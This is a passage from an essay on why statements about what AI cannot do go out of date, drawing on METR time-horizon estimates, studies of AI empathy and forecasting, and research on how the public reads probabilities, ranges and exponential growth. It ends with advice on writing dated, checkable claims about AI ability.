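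De Winter and Dodou defend the list against these critics because it is simple, people understand it, and it gives a definite answer about what to automate. They argue that theories about partnership between people and machines give no such answer and are hard to test against data. For them, the core of the list is the rule that a function should be automated only when a machine does it better. That rule has lasted, although it ignores the changes that Dekker and Woods describe. The rule doesn't specify which functions machines do better, so anyone applying it needs a recent measurement. The list's 11 comparisons supplied those measurements for 1951, and they are the part people kept quoting.

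### "AI handles routine work, people supply empathy and judgement"

Many organisations now use some version of this sentence. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence no substitute for real learning* describes a related military idea. The chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted the "centaur", a person and a computer working together, and in 2015 the American deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, began to argue for "centaur warfighting", which would combine human judgement with the speed of AI. The writer Cory Doctorow has responded with the "reverse-centaur", a machine whose human assistants make up for its defects. A customer-service worker who spends the day apologising for a chatbot is supplying empathy and judgement, but probably not in the way the sentence suggests.

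The word "routine" makes the first half of the sentence nearly impossible to refute. Economists have defined routine tasks as those that follow explicit rules, so that machines can do them. In 2003 Levy, Murnane and David Autor classed driving through city traffic and reading a handwritten cheque as non-routine. A decade later, Frey and Osborne reported that engineers understood both problems well enough to automate many related tasks. If a task becomes "routine" once a computer can do it, AI will always handle the routine work and nothing else. In the everyday sense of the word, the claim is false, because a Millennium Prize Problem was not routine work.

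Ayers and colleagues tested the claim about empathy in a 2023 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They took 195 medical questions that people had asked and doctors had answered on Reddit, and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Health professionals then rated both sets of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 79% of the time and rated 45% of its answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors' answers.

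The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they were volunteers and wrote 52 words on average, while ChatGPT wrote 211. The raters were also not the patients who had asked the questions. But other researchers have found similar results. Howcroft and colleagues collected 15 such studies in a 2025 review for the *British Medical Bulletin*, and 13 favoured AI. The other two were both about dermatology. In the studies they could combine, AI's advantage was equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale, and those studies used versions of ChatGPT that are now very old. The review covers only written replies, so it leaves out tone of voice and comforting touch.

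Readers also care who wrote the reply. Reis and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 that people rated medical advice as less empathetic and less reliable when they believed AI had written it or helped a doctor write it, although the advice was the same.

The claim that AI can't write a reply that readers find empathetic was already false when Ayers and colleagues published their study. "Patients want a person to care about them" may well be true, and may stay true for a long time, but it describes what patients want rather than what AI can do. If empathy means feeling something for the patient, a study of ratings can't settle whether AI has it.

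Judgement is harder to test, because people often disagree about what good judgement is. Forecasting avoids much of this problem, since forecasts can be checked against what happens. In Metaculus' contest between professional forecasters and the best AI programs, the professionals led by 11 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, 9 in the fourth, 18 in the first quarter of 2025 and 20 in the second. Metaculus titled its reports on the 2025 results "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots" and "Pros Maintain Clear Lead".

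Someone who wrote in autumn 2025 that AI lacked the judgement of a good forecaster could therefore point to four comparisons, with a gap that seemed to be growing. The growth may have been chance, because the 95% interval was about 20 points wide for the fourth quarter of 2024 and 17 points wide for the second quarter of 2025. That claim was out of date within about half a year. The gap had nearly gone on questions from early 2026, and in the summer the professionals' lead in Wilson's figures was 0.26 points, which is not statistically significant. The comparison is also no longer strictly between people and AI, since forecasters can consult language models themselves.

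Well-informed people disagreed widely about when AI would match the best human forecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described a podcast on which the forecaster Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up on the institute's own test.

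In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) questions what part of that test measures. For some questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, which is already a good forecast. By August 2026 the institute had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved market questions had done worse than the price they were given. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. One AI system and the median superforecaster came close, so their similar scores on these questions may show only that both stayed near the market price. The Metaculus result is better evidence, though a tie between two teams of ten over one summer doesn't show that AI is equally good on every kind of question.

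AI now does about as well as professionals at some kinds of judgement, such as estimating the chance that a company will file for a share sale. It is still clearly worse at others, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, and METR and OpenAI found its research judgement lacking. Saying that people are better than AI at "judgement" is therefore partly right and partly out of date.

### What "AI cannot do X" leaves out

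A doctor, a software engineer and a lawyer might all agree with the sentence "AI cannot discharge a patient from hospital" and mean different things by it.

The statement "AI can't discharge a patient" has no date, so readers will apply it to whatever AI exists when they read it. It also doesn't identify a system. A chatbot without access to hospital records can't discharge anyone, but the same model might do most of the discharge work if the hospital connected it to the records, the pharmacy and the transport desk. Better software around a model can nearly double its score, as it did on SWE-bench Verified. Many people judge AI by a free chatbot or a product they tried last year, so they may sincerely report that AI can't do something when they have only found that one restricted or outdated product couldn't.

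"Cannot" also leaves out the success rate. If a system drafts a safe discharge plan nine times out of ten, a researcher might reasonably write that AI can plan discharges, and a ward manager who accepts the same figure might reasonably write that it can't, because the manager gives more weight to the failures.

The definition of the task can change too. Frey and Osborne point out that electric light automated lamplighting without a robot that could climb lamp-posts. Similarly, Kiva Systems put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that robots did not have to learn to find their way by sight. An expert who had studied whether robots could navigate an ordinary warehouse might have correctly said no shortly before robots took over the work. A hospital could similarly send patients home with monitors and readmit them at the first sign of trouble. Discharge would then be easier to reverse,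 and a less reliable system might be good enough.

Finally, "cannot" often means "may not" or "should not". If a hospital's policy requires a doctor's signature to discharge a patient, AI can't discharge one, however good its judgment. It is harder to notice when "cannot" rests on values. Frey and Osborne argue that generating something new is the easy part of computer creativity, and that the main obstacle is stating clearly what we value. Because people's values differ, they would still disagree about whether a computer was creative even if engineers solved every technical problem. A benchmark score won't change the mind of someone who believes that real art has to come from a human life, because the score isn't evidence against that belief.

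These parts of the sentence change at very different speeds. A new model can raise a success rate overnight, and an engineer can connect a new tool in an afternoon. Laws usually take years, and some values may never change. To estimate how long a "cannot" will stay true, we need to know which of these it depends on.

### How long a claim about task length lasts

For one kind of claim, a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a company states that AI can't complete software projects that would take a skilled person a month. If N is the length of the project, h is the current time horizon and d is the doubling time, the claim has a remaining lifetime of

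L = d × log₂(N/h)

because the horizon has to double log₂(N/h) times before it reaches N. A working month is about 160 hours, and the longest horizon that METR reported in November 2026 was 27 hours:

- 160/27 is about 5.9, which is about 2.6 doublings.
- At 3.6 months per doubling, the claim lasts about 9 months, until August 2027.
- At 7 months per doubling, it lasts about 18 months, until May 2028.

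Success in half of attempts is a low standard for saying that AI "can" do a task. At a stricter success rate p, AI's horizon is shorter, so the claim takes longer to go out of date. On METR's success curve, the stricter standard extends the claim's lifetime by ln(p/(1 − p))/b doublings of the horizon, where b is the steepness of the curve. If b is 0.6, as in the earlier examples, a standard of 80% adds 2.3 doublings. The table gives the lifetimes in months.

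| "AI can't do a task that takes a person ..." | 50% success, 3.6-month doubling | 50% success, 7-month doubling | 80% success, 3.6-month doubling | 80% success, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a week (40 hours) | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| a month (160 hours) | 9 | 18 | 18 | 34 |
| a year (2,000 hours) | 22 | 43 | 31 | 60 |

Choosing a longer task keeps a claim current for surprisingly little extra time. A year-long project is 12.5 times as long as a month-long one, but at the faster rate the claim about it goes out of date only 13 months later. Raising the standard from 50% to 80% adds eight months at that rate, whatever the task's length.

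We can check the formula against a claim that is already out of date. For an eight-hour task, N is smaller than h and the lifetime is about minus six months, so "AI can't do a day's work" should have stopped being true around May 2026. But METR had already estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The formula's date is about three months late, perhaps because the November tasks were harder than the earlier ones. Three months is a small error for a claim about year-long projects, but it is longer than the predicted lifetime of a claim about week-long ones.

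The starting figure is also uncertain. If METR's human times are too high and the current horizon is really about 12 hours, every lifetime in the 3.6-month columns grows by a little over four months. The 80% columns also assume that the success curve stays as steep as it is now. If it flattens, the claims at 80% last longer.

Other kinds of work need their own values of h and d, which can be very different. The claim "AI can't complete two-hour tasks unaided four times out of five" is probably already false on METR's tasks. But the rough calculation from OpenAI's internal figures put the 80% horizon for its researchers' own tasks at 16 minutes in October, up from 13 minutes in March. At that pace, the horizon doubles every year and a half to two years, and the claim would stay true for around five years. Two measurements seven months apart are too few to support a five-year forecast, but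 they do show that the same claim can be out of date for one set of tasks and still hold for another.

The formula doesn't apply to tasks that are hard for reasons other than length, or to work for which nobody has measured a horizon, such as work that has to succeed 99 times in 100. It also doesn't apply to claims that depend on a rule or a value, because they have no doubling time. When a claim about ability goes out of date, the best available AI system has the new ability, but the system a particular hospital has bought may not.

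### The case for fixed statements

People who write fixed statements often have good reasons. A nurse on a night shift has to know who decides about a drug, and an answer that changed with each new model would be dangerous. A college designing a three-year course has to make assumptions about which skills will still matter when it ends. A frightened patient would probably rather hear that a person is in charge than hear a success rate with a confidence interval. A simple statement that is slightly out of date could easily do less harm than an accurate one that nobody remembers.

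But a statement can serve most of this purpose without claiming anything about ability. A nurse who reads "A doctor decides about your care and answers for the decision" knows whom to call, and the statement would remain true even if AI became better at diagnosis than every doctor at the hospital. Worcestershire's promise that AI never makes decisions alone is already a rule of this kind. The hospital can keep that promise however much AI improves, because it depends on the hospital's own conduct.

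Reassuring patients with a rule is also less likely to backfire. If a leaflet tells them that AI can't interpret a scan, and they later read that it can, they may start to doubt the rest of the leaflet. A rule can still fail in practice if doctors approve every suggestion within seconds, and the 1951 warning about monitoring machines gives some reason to expect this. If AI alone ever made fewer mistakes than a doctor working with AI, keeping the rule to reassure patients would harm some of them. The hospital and its patients could then argue openly about whether to keep it, which is difficult when the leaflet says a doctor is needed because of what AI can't do.

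The reply works only partly for training. A rule about who is accountable helps decide what to teach, because a radiologist who signs a report has to be able to tell when it is wrong, however good the AI is. But deciding how many radiologists to train requires a forecast of both AI's ability and demand. Levy and Murnane used their boundary to argue that schools should teach literacy, communication and complex problem-solving. That advice was probably good for the children who received it, even though driving soon became a poor example of work that computers couldn't do. Broad advice about education can still be good when some of the reasons for it turn out to be wrong, but advice to enter or avoid a particular occupation is much more likely to become bad advice.

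### Limits that have lasted

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. In 2013 Frey and Osborne expected that handling irregular objects in cluttered places would remain largely unsolved for a decade or two, and they repeated the point in their reappraisal. Parents, for example, still change nappies themselves. The very short time horizon estimated for making coffee also fits this pattern.

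This limit applies to physical work in places that nobody has arranged for a robot, such as most people's kitchens. Robots do a great deal of physical work in factories and warehouses, mostly because engineers have made the surroundings predictable. The limit has lasted for 38 years without any law or convention to protect it, which makes it a better basis for a lasting statement than anything about creativity, though not for a permanent one.

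A few predictions about human work have done well because they relied less on what machines couldn't do. In 1960 the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon predicted that a larger share of workers would have jobs in which face-to-face service was important. He was "far less confident" about which occupations those would be. In 2004 Levy and Murnane judged Simon largely right. His prediction depended partly on what people want from one another, which changes more slowly than software.

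Responsibility has also stayed with people. A court can hold a doctor or a hospital liable for a wrong discharge, but not the AI model that recommended it. Only a change in the law would remove that limit.

People are still poor at watching an automatic system for hours and taking over when it fails, and this is the claim in the 1951 report that has held up best. A better-designed job could reduce the problem, but a more capable machine may make it worse, because the person watching it will have less to do.

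## How non-specialists understand probabilities, ranges and exponential growth

Instead of writing "AI can't plan a discharge," a hospital could publish a forecast such as "AI will probably be able to plan most routine discharges by 2028, though it could take until 2031." This includes a date and the uncertainty around it, but it only helps if readers understand "probably" and the range roughly as the hospital meant them.

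Few experiments have tested how the public interprets forecasts of AI capabilities. Most of the evidence comes from climate science, medicine, intelligence work and weather forecasting, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

### Words for probability

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to lead the work, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

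Kent proposed fixing "probable" at 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" at 93%, give or take about 6. Many colleagues resisted, and he called them the poets. Official scales are now common, but they differ. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for 55% to 80%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for anything above 66%, so only the agencies would call a 60% chance "likely".

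A scale that defines probability words also does little for readers who don't know it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities its authors had in mind. The answers were consistently closer to 50% than the official definitions. Volunteers gave lower probabilities for "very likely" than its definition of more than 90%, and higher ones for "very unlikely" than its definition. Their answers came closer to the definitions when the sentences included the numbers beside the words. A larger study by Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages.

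People interpret probability words more accurately when the numbers appear in the same sentence. In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the scale of probability terms used by US intelligence agencies on 924 people. With words alone, 32% of answers matched the scale. When the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", 66% did, though that still left about a third wrong. Putting the scale in a separate window or a pop-up note made no substantial difference, presumably because few people looked at it.

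Patients can badly misread such words. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) compared two ways of describing side effects to 120 people with heart disease. Constipation affects about 2.5% of those who take a certain statin, a rate that European guidance calls "common". People who read "common" put their own risk at 34% on average, while those who saw the figure put it at 8%. Both groups overestimated the risk, but the average error was more than five times as large among those who read the word.

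People almost certainly read probability words in AI forecasts as closer to 50% than intended, since this effect appears in many languages and has little to do with the climate. The size of the effect is harder to predict. In the 2009 study, people's interpretations varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change, and other researchers have found that readers assign the same word a higher probability when the outcome is severe. A nurse who fears for her job and a manager who has just bought the software may therefore read different odds into "AI will probably do this by 2028".

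The way a question asks for a probability can also change the number people give. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the question asked for odds of "1 in X" and included examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The survey measured how people state probabilities rather than how they read them, but it suggests that many had no firm number in mind. Format should matter much less for familiar events such as side effects.

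### What a range does to trust

Press officers often leave out uncertainty because they expect it to make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total (*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, 2020). Participants read about a figure such as a change in unemployment. Some saw the number alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others were told in words that it might be somewhat higher or lower.

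People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and most of that drop came from the verbal version. Readers who see a vague hedge learn that the number may be wrong but not by how much, so they may suspect the worst or think the writer is hiding something.

These were mostly figures about the present, and a forecast might be different. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty Around Statistics, on Public Trust*. In their first study, with 10,519 people in several countries, giving a numerical range around a COVID-19 statistic at most slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in the source. A second study found much the same for future figures as for current ones. Verbal hedges without a range lowered trust in both the number and the source, though the effect varied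 with the context.

A forecaster also needs to keep people's trust after being wrong. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc had participants decide whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Those who saw the chance of freezing as well as the expected temperature made better decisions. They also trusted the forecast more and lost less of that trust when it was wrong.

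This is encouraging for anyone who has to publish AI forecasts, but those forecasts differ in two ways from the figures in the trust experiments. The experiments used the kind of figures that public bodies publish, whereas many AI forecasts come from companies with something to sell, and a range may not help a source that readers already distrust. AI ranges can also be very wide. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and some readers may take a range like that to mean that nobody knows anything.

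Some readers will misjudge which values within a range are most likely. In *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) asked people how they pictured the values within a numerical range. Some thought the middle was most likely, as it usually is, and others thought every value was equally likely. More people favoured the middle when they were also given a best estimate. For Opus 4.6, someone who sees only the two ends of the range and picks the halfway point will get about 36 hours, three times METR's central estimate of 12. METR's intervals extend much further above the central estimate than below it, so leaving that estimate out makes AI look more capable than METR estimates.

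### Doubling

People are bad at extending exponential growth by eye. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed participants a series of rising numbers, or a graph of them, and asked for a later value. Two-thirds of the participants often gave less than a tenth of the right answer. Faster growth made the errors worse. Neither explaining exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience of it helped.

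Treating exponential growth as linear can make an AI forecast much too low. The time horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, an average of 1.3 hours a month. Someone who continues that as a straight line expects 58 hours by November 2028. If the time horizon instead doubles every seven months, the slow rate, it would reach about 290 hours by then. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 2,700.

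The pandemic led researchers to look again for ways to reduce the bias. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases*, described a country with 974 cases of a disease. Without restrictions cases would grow by 26% a day, and with them by 9%. Participants had to judge how much the restrictions would achieve in 30 days. The right answer comes from two calculations:

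- Without restrictions, 974 × 1.26³⁰ is about 1,000,000 cases.
- With restrictions, 974 × 1.09³⁰ is about 13,000 cases.

The restrictions prevent about 987,000 cases, but most participants guessed far too low. They did better when the researchers described the same growth as cases doubling every three days without restrictions and every eight days with them. They did best when asked how much time the restrictions would gain. Reaching a million cases takes about ten doublings, which is 30 days at the fast rate and 80 at the slow one, so the correct answer is 50 days, which the median participant gave.

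The same change of wording works for AI. "Doubling every 3.6 months" and "growing by 21% a month" describe the same trend, but the first is probably easier to grasp. Asking when AI will reach a given task length also makes some errors look less dramatic. If METR's current figure is double the true value, the fast forecast for November 2028 falls from 2,700 hours to 1,350, but AI would reach any given task length only 3.6 months later.

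Warning people about the bias may also help, despite the 1975 result. In three US studies in late March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that participants tended to see the growth in coronavirus cases as linear (*Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing*, 2020). When the researchers told participants to avoid this mistake, their estimates rose, and so did their support for restrictions.

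An instruction like this raises people's estimates whether or not the growth will continue. In March 2020, that made the estimates more accurate. With AI, people disagree about how long the trend will last, and a presenter who teaches a board to think in doublings also teaches it, perhaps unintentionally, to expect more of them. The experiments show how to get people to follow a given growth rate, but they don't help a presenter choose the rate.

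### Graphs, fans and dots

The scale of a graph can hide growth or exaggerate it. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary scale the same data look nearly flat for years and then rise steeply. For *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed Americans a graph of COVID-19 deaths on one scale or the other. About 84% of those who saw the ordinary scale answered a basic question about the graph correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also made less accurate predictions.

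It is less clear whether the scale changes which policies people support. Romano and colleagues found that it did, but a similar experiment in Canada by Sevi, Aviña and colleagues (2020) found no effect on support for confinement. For AI, a logarithmic scale makes it easier to check whether growth is steady, but an ordinary scale is the one most people can read. On an ordinary scale, exponential growth always looks flat in the past and like a sudden take-off in the present, whichever year someone draws the chart.

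Fan charts show how a forecast becomes less certain with time. Shaded bands spread out from the latest figure, darkest where the result is most likely. The Bank of England has used fan charts for inflation since 1996. The most similar well-tested graphic is the cone on American hurricane maps, which widens because forecasters are less sure where the storm will be in three days than in one. Ruginski, Boone and colleagues (2016), in *Non-expert Interpretations of Hurricane Forecast Uncertainty Visualizations*, found that viewers tended to read the widening cone as a growing storm. Viewers could make a similar mistake with a fan chart of AI ability, since both the trend and the width of the fan increase to the right, and could easily take the top edge as the forecast.

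Showing a forecast as dots makes it harder to forget that it covers many possible results. A quantile dotplot divides the forecast into equally likely outcomes, often 20 or 50, and draws a dot for each. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested these plots in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. Participants decided when to leave for a bus and earned money for good choices. Those who saw 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible amount, five percentage points more than those who saw only a single predicted time, and their choices were more consistent. Participants who read written probabilities did less well, and their results depended on which probability the text gave.

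Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 could be shown as 20 dots, each worth 5%. Four would lie below 15 hours, six between 15 and 24, six between 24 and 40, and four above 40. METR's result of 27 hours would fall in the third group, and a viewer could see at once that it was unremarkable. However, the benefit may be smaller for a board that sees one AI forecast a year than for a bus passenger, who uses the dots to make the same decision every day and soon learns what they mean.

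### What readers made of METR's graph

METR's graph of time horizons is probably the most widely shared picture of AI progress. ErnestScribbler quotes a description of it as "the most important chart in the world". Naam calls such charts badly misleading, but writes that for years this one was among the clearest ways to show that AI was improving exponentially. It also combines most of the difficulties described above, because readers have to understand a probability, a wide interval and a doubling time in a unit that only looks familiar.

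The hours on the vertical axis are a human's working time, but many readers took them to be hours of unsupervised work by an AI. Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors, responded to this and other misreadings in a January 2026 note for METR. The mistake is understandable when a chart about autonomous systems has a point labelled "5 hours".

Another misreading is that a horizon of one working day means AI can do everyone's job. METR's FAQ rejects this because the test tasks are mostly software and much tidier than most jobs. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. Suppose an engineer has to step in ten times a day for six minutes each time. A better model needs help only five times, but its failures are more complicated and take twelve minutes each to fix, so the engineer still loses an hour a day.

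Readers also treated the points as precise. METR had given Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Writing the estimate as "4 hours 49 minutes" was unfortunate because it suggests the figure is accurate to the minute. METR could have written "about 5 hours, and perhaps anywhere from 2 to 20" without leaving out anything it knew.

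Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that the next estimate, for Opus 4.6 in February, "turned the dial from feverish to panicked" because the trend was speeding up. But the bottom of the estimate's interval, 5.3 hours, was the same as METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5 on the same set of tasks. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than this overlap suggests, because models tend to fail on the same tasks. The new model was very probably better, but METR couldn't say by how much. The evidence of acceleration was also uncertain. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, the new, shorter doubling time still lay within the confidence interval of the old one. METR pointed out that this is only weak reassurance, since many tasks were in both sets and the two results should have been close anyway.

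It was still reasonable to be impressed by the estimate. Cotra knew how wide the interval was and raised the January forecast anyway. Dismissing the estimate because the interval was wide would also have been a mistake.

Coast FM also compared AI with the pandemic, and quoted an entrepreneur who summed up doubling as "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything". The phrase vividly counters the tendency to extend growth in a straight line, but it is less good as a description of the time-horizon graph. An epidemic grows exponentially because each case causes more cases, and it slows when the virus runs out of people to infect. Nobody has an equally well-understood mechanism for time horizons. The bigger problem is the word "everything", because the graph measures only software tasks.

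Kwa was pessimistic about correcting any of this, and told MIT Technology Review early in 2026 that hype would strip out the caveats whatever METR did. In November METR added longer tasks and judgement tasks. Kinniment and colleagues now name the field in their title, "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities", and warn there that these "are getting harder to measure". The release also includes a section of robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics. The previous month, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, particularly as the tasks get longer.

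The early coverage supports half of Kwa's prediction. Faisal's headline, "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work", omits the success rate and the focus on software. On the curve used earlier (b = 0.6), an AI with a 27-hour horizon would finish only about 42% of 40-hour tasks, which few readers would describe as "can finish". Newsroom America also refers to tasks that models "could successfully complete" without giving a success rate. But both headlines include the finding that AI lags on judgement.

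The judgement gap may have survived in press coverage because METR presented it as a result. "No model designed a useful test" is newsworthy by itself, while "at a 50% success rate" is a qualification that an editor can cut and still have a grammatical sentence. Coverage in two minor outlets can't establish this explanation, but a simple experiment could test it by presenting the same limitation as either a finding or a footnote and asking people a week later what they remember.

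### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

Specialists themselves misdescribed a number in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's November 2025 report. The report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer.

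The survey had asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match for what had happened, rather than asking for that chance. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, explains why the two differ and credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing the problem.

Suppose an election forecast gives a candidate 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points. The candidate's chance of winning is then about 84%. Both numbers come from the same forecast, and anyone who mixes them up will badly misjudge the race. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found in *Projecting Confidence* that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning confuse many people and make them more certain of the result than forecasts of vote share do.

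For the panel, let q be a member's own probability of rapid progress. Let r be the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and s the share that will choose it anyway if progress is not. The panel scored answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average to expect:

answer = q × r + (1 − q) × s

An answer of 23% fits very different beliefs about AI, depending on what the member thinks of the other panellists.

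| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid (r) | Share choosing it if not (s) | Chance of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 26% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

Probably not many members worked this out. The question, with its descriptions of the three scenarios, ran to three and a half pages and didn't repeat at the end what members had to estimate. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. The published 23% is therefore probably an average of answers to two or three different questions, and nobody can now separate those answers.

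Murphy and colleagues had a good reason for the unusual wording. People in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress was rapid, so a direct question could never be scored, and they asked about votes because those can be counted. Murphy and colleagues also replied that their main findings rested on several pieces of evidence and that this error had little effect on those findings. titotal accepted both points but noted that this was one of the few questions about AI progress in general, and that the report's announcement had used it twice. titotal proposed asking for the plain probability as well, even though it can't be scored.

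By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. That is accurate, though a hurried reader may still read this as the scenario's probability. People misread much simpler forecasts too. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what "A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow" means. It means that it rains on three out of ten days with such a forecast, but most people chose that answer only in New York. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Weather forecasts also have the advantage that people see hundreds of them and experience the outcomes.

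Like "serious possibility" in Kent's work, "rapid" means different things to different readers. The panel's slowest scenario for 2030, called "slow", had AI handling about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots making coffee in some homes. Newspaper readers who see "slow progress" will imagine something much more modest. People disagreed even about the full descriptions. Some told the researchers in 2025 that the slow scenario had already happened, while one critic, commenting on titotal's post, put the chance that it would happen by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand.

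## How organisations can word and revise statements about AI ability

When outsiders pointed out that the Forecasting Research Institute had misdescribed its 23% figure, the institute reworded the sentence within weeks. It could do so because someone there was still responsible for the sentence. Many public statements about AI have no one responsible for them. For example, NHS England no longer updates the website that carries its template sentence about ambient scribes, but clinics can still copy the sentence.

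### Bodies that report on AI regularly

The International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries back, first appeared in January 2025 as a summary for policymakers. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", so they issued an update the same year. A second update followed on 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025), and the next full edition came out on 3 February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). There were therefore four publications in about 13 months, but the second update covers safeguards and risk management (International AI Safety Report, *Second Key Update*, 2025), so claims about ability probably changed less often than that.

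The 2026 edition records that AI had reached gold-medal level in mathematics, as Fattahi (2026) notes in a commentary with the same title. Seven months later, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The gold-medal statement is still true of 2025, but anyone who uses it to judge how good AI is at mathematics now will badly underestimate it. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the same edition also describes AI as uneven, able to solve advanced problems while struggling with simpler ones. That description still fits the results that METR and OpenAI published in November.

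The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, drew on two years of its own tests for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, dated 18 December 2025, is meant to show "what frontier AI systems can and cannot currently do". The word "currently" soon became inaccurate. Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic a few weeks before the factsheet, had a time horizon of about five hours, and by November 2026 public models reached 27 hours.

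The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 report was its first of this kind, so there is no older edition to compare it with. The institute publishes newer results in blog posts, which someone who downloads the report as a PDF won't see. In a post of 26 October 2026, it finds that filtering the training data of biological models works as a safeguard but is "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning further training by someone else. The limit is in the same sentence as the finding, which makes it harder to leave out.

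The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives ratings instead of test results because, it argues, benchmark results alone are unclear to people outside the field. Its AI Capability Indicators compare AI with people on nine abilities. Each has five levels, from very basic functioning to full human capacity, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators*. The OECD released the indicators on 3 June 2025 as a beta version, which signals that they are likely to change. It has since published a technical report that responds to early criticism from computer scientists and policymakers.

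A five-level scale goes out of date slowly, because AI can improve a great deal without reaching the next level. Readers may therefore miss a year of large improvements. The scale also stops at human capacity, so it has no level for a system that solves a problem no person has solved.

In 2026 the OECD used the indicators to measure the gap between AI's abilities and what each occupation requires. The gap was smallest for office and administrative support, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. The OECD (2026) cautions that the actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice.

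### Dated statements

A hospital can't test AI models for two years, but it can state what it has checked. Suppose it wants to publish "AI writes our clinic letters accurately". (The hospital and its figures are invented, here and in the rest of the section.) The sentence needs four changes:

- Name the system and the task. "AI" becomes "version 4.2 of our ambient scribe", and "clinic letters" becomes "outpatient letters".
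- Replace the adjective with a count. "Accurately" becomes "clinicians checked 200 drafts and found six with an error that could have affected a patient's care".
- Add the date of the check, October 2026.
- Add what nobody has checked, such as appointments with an interpreter.

Six errors in 200 is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%. The new sentence is longer and less reassuring, but it will still be true in 2030 because it describes what happened in October 2026.

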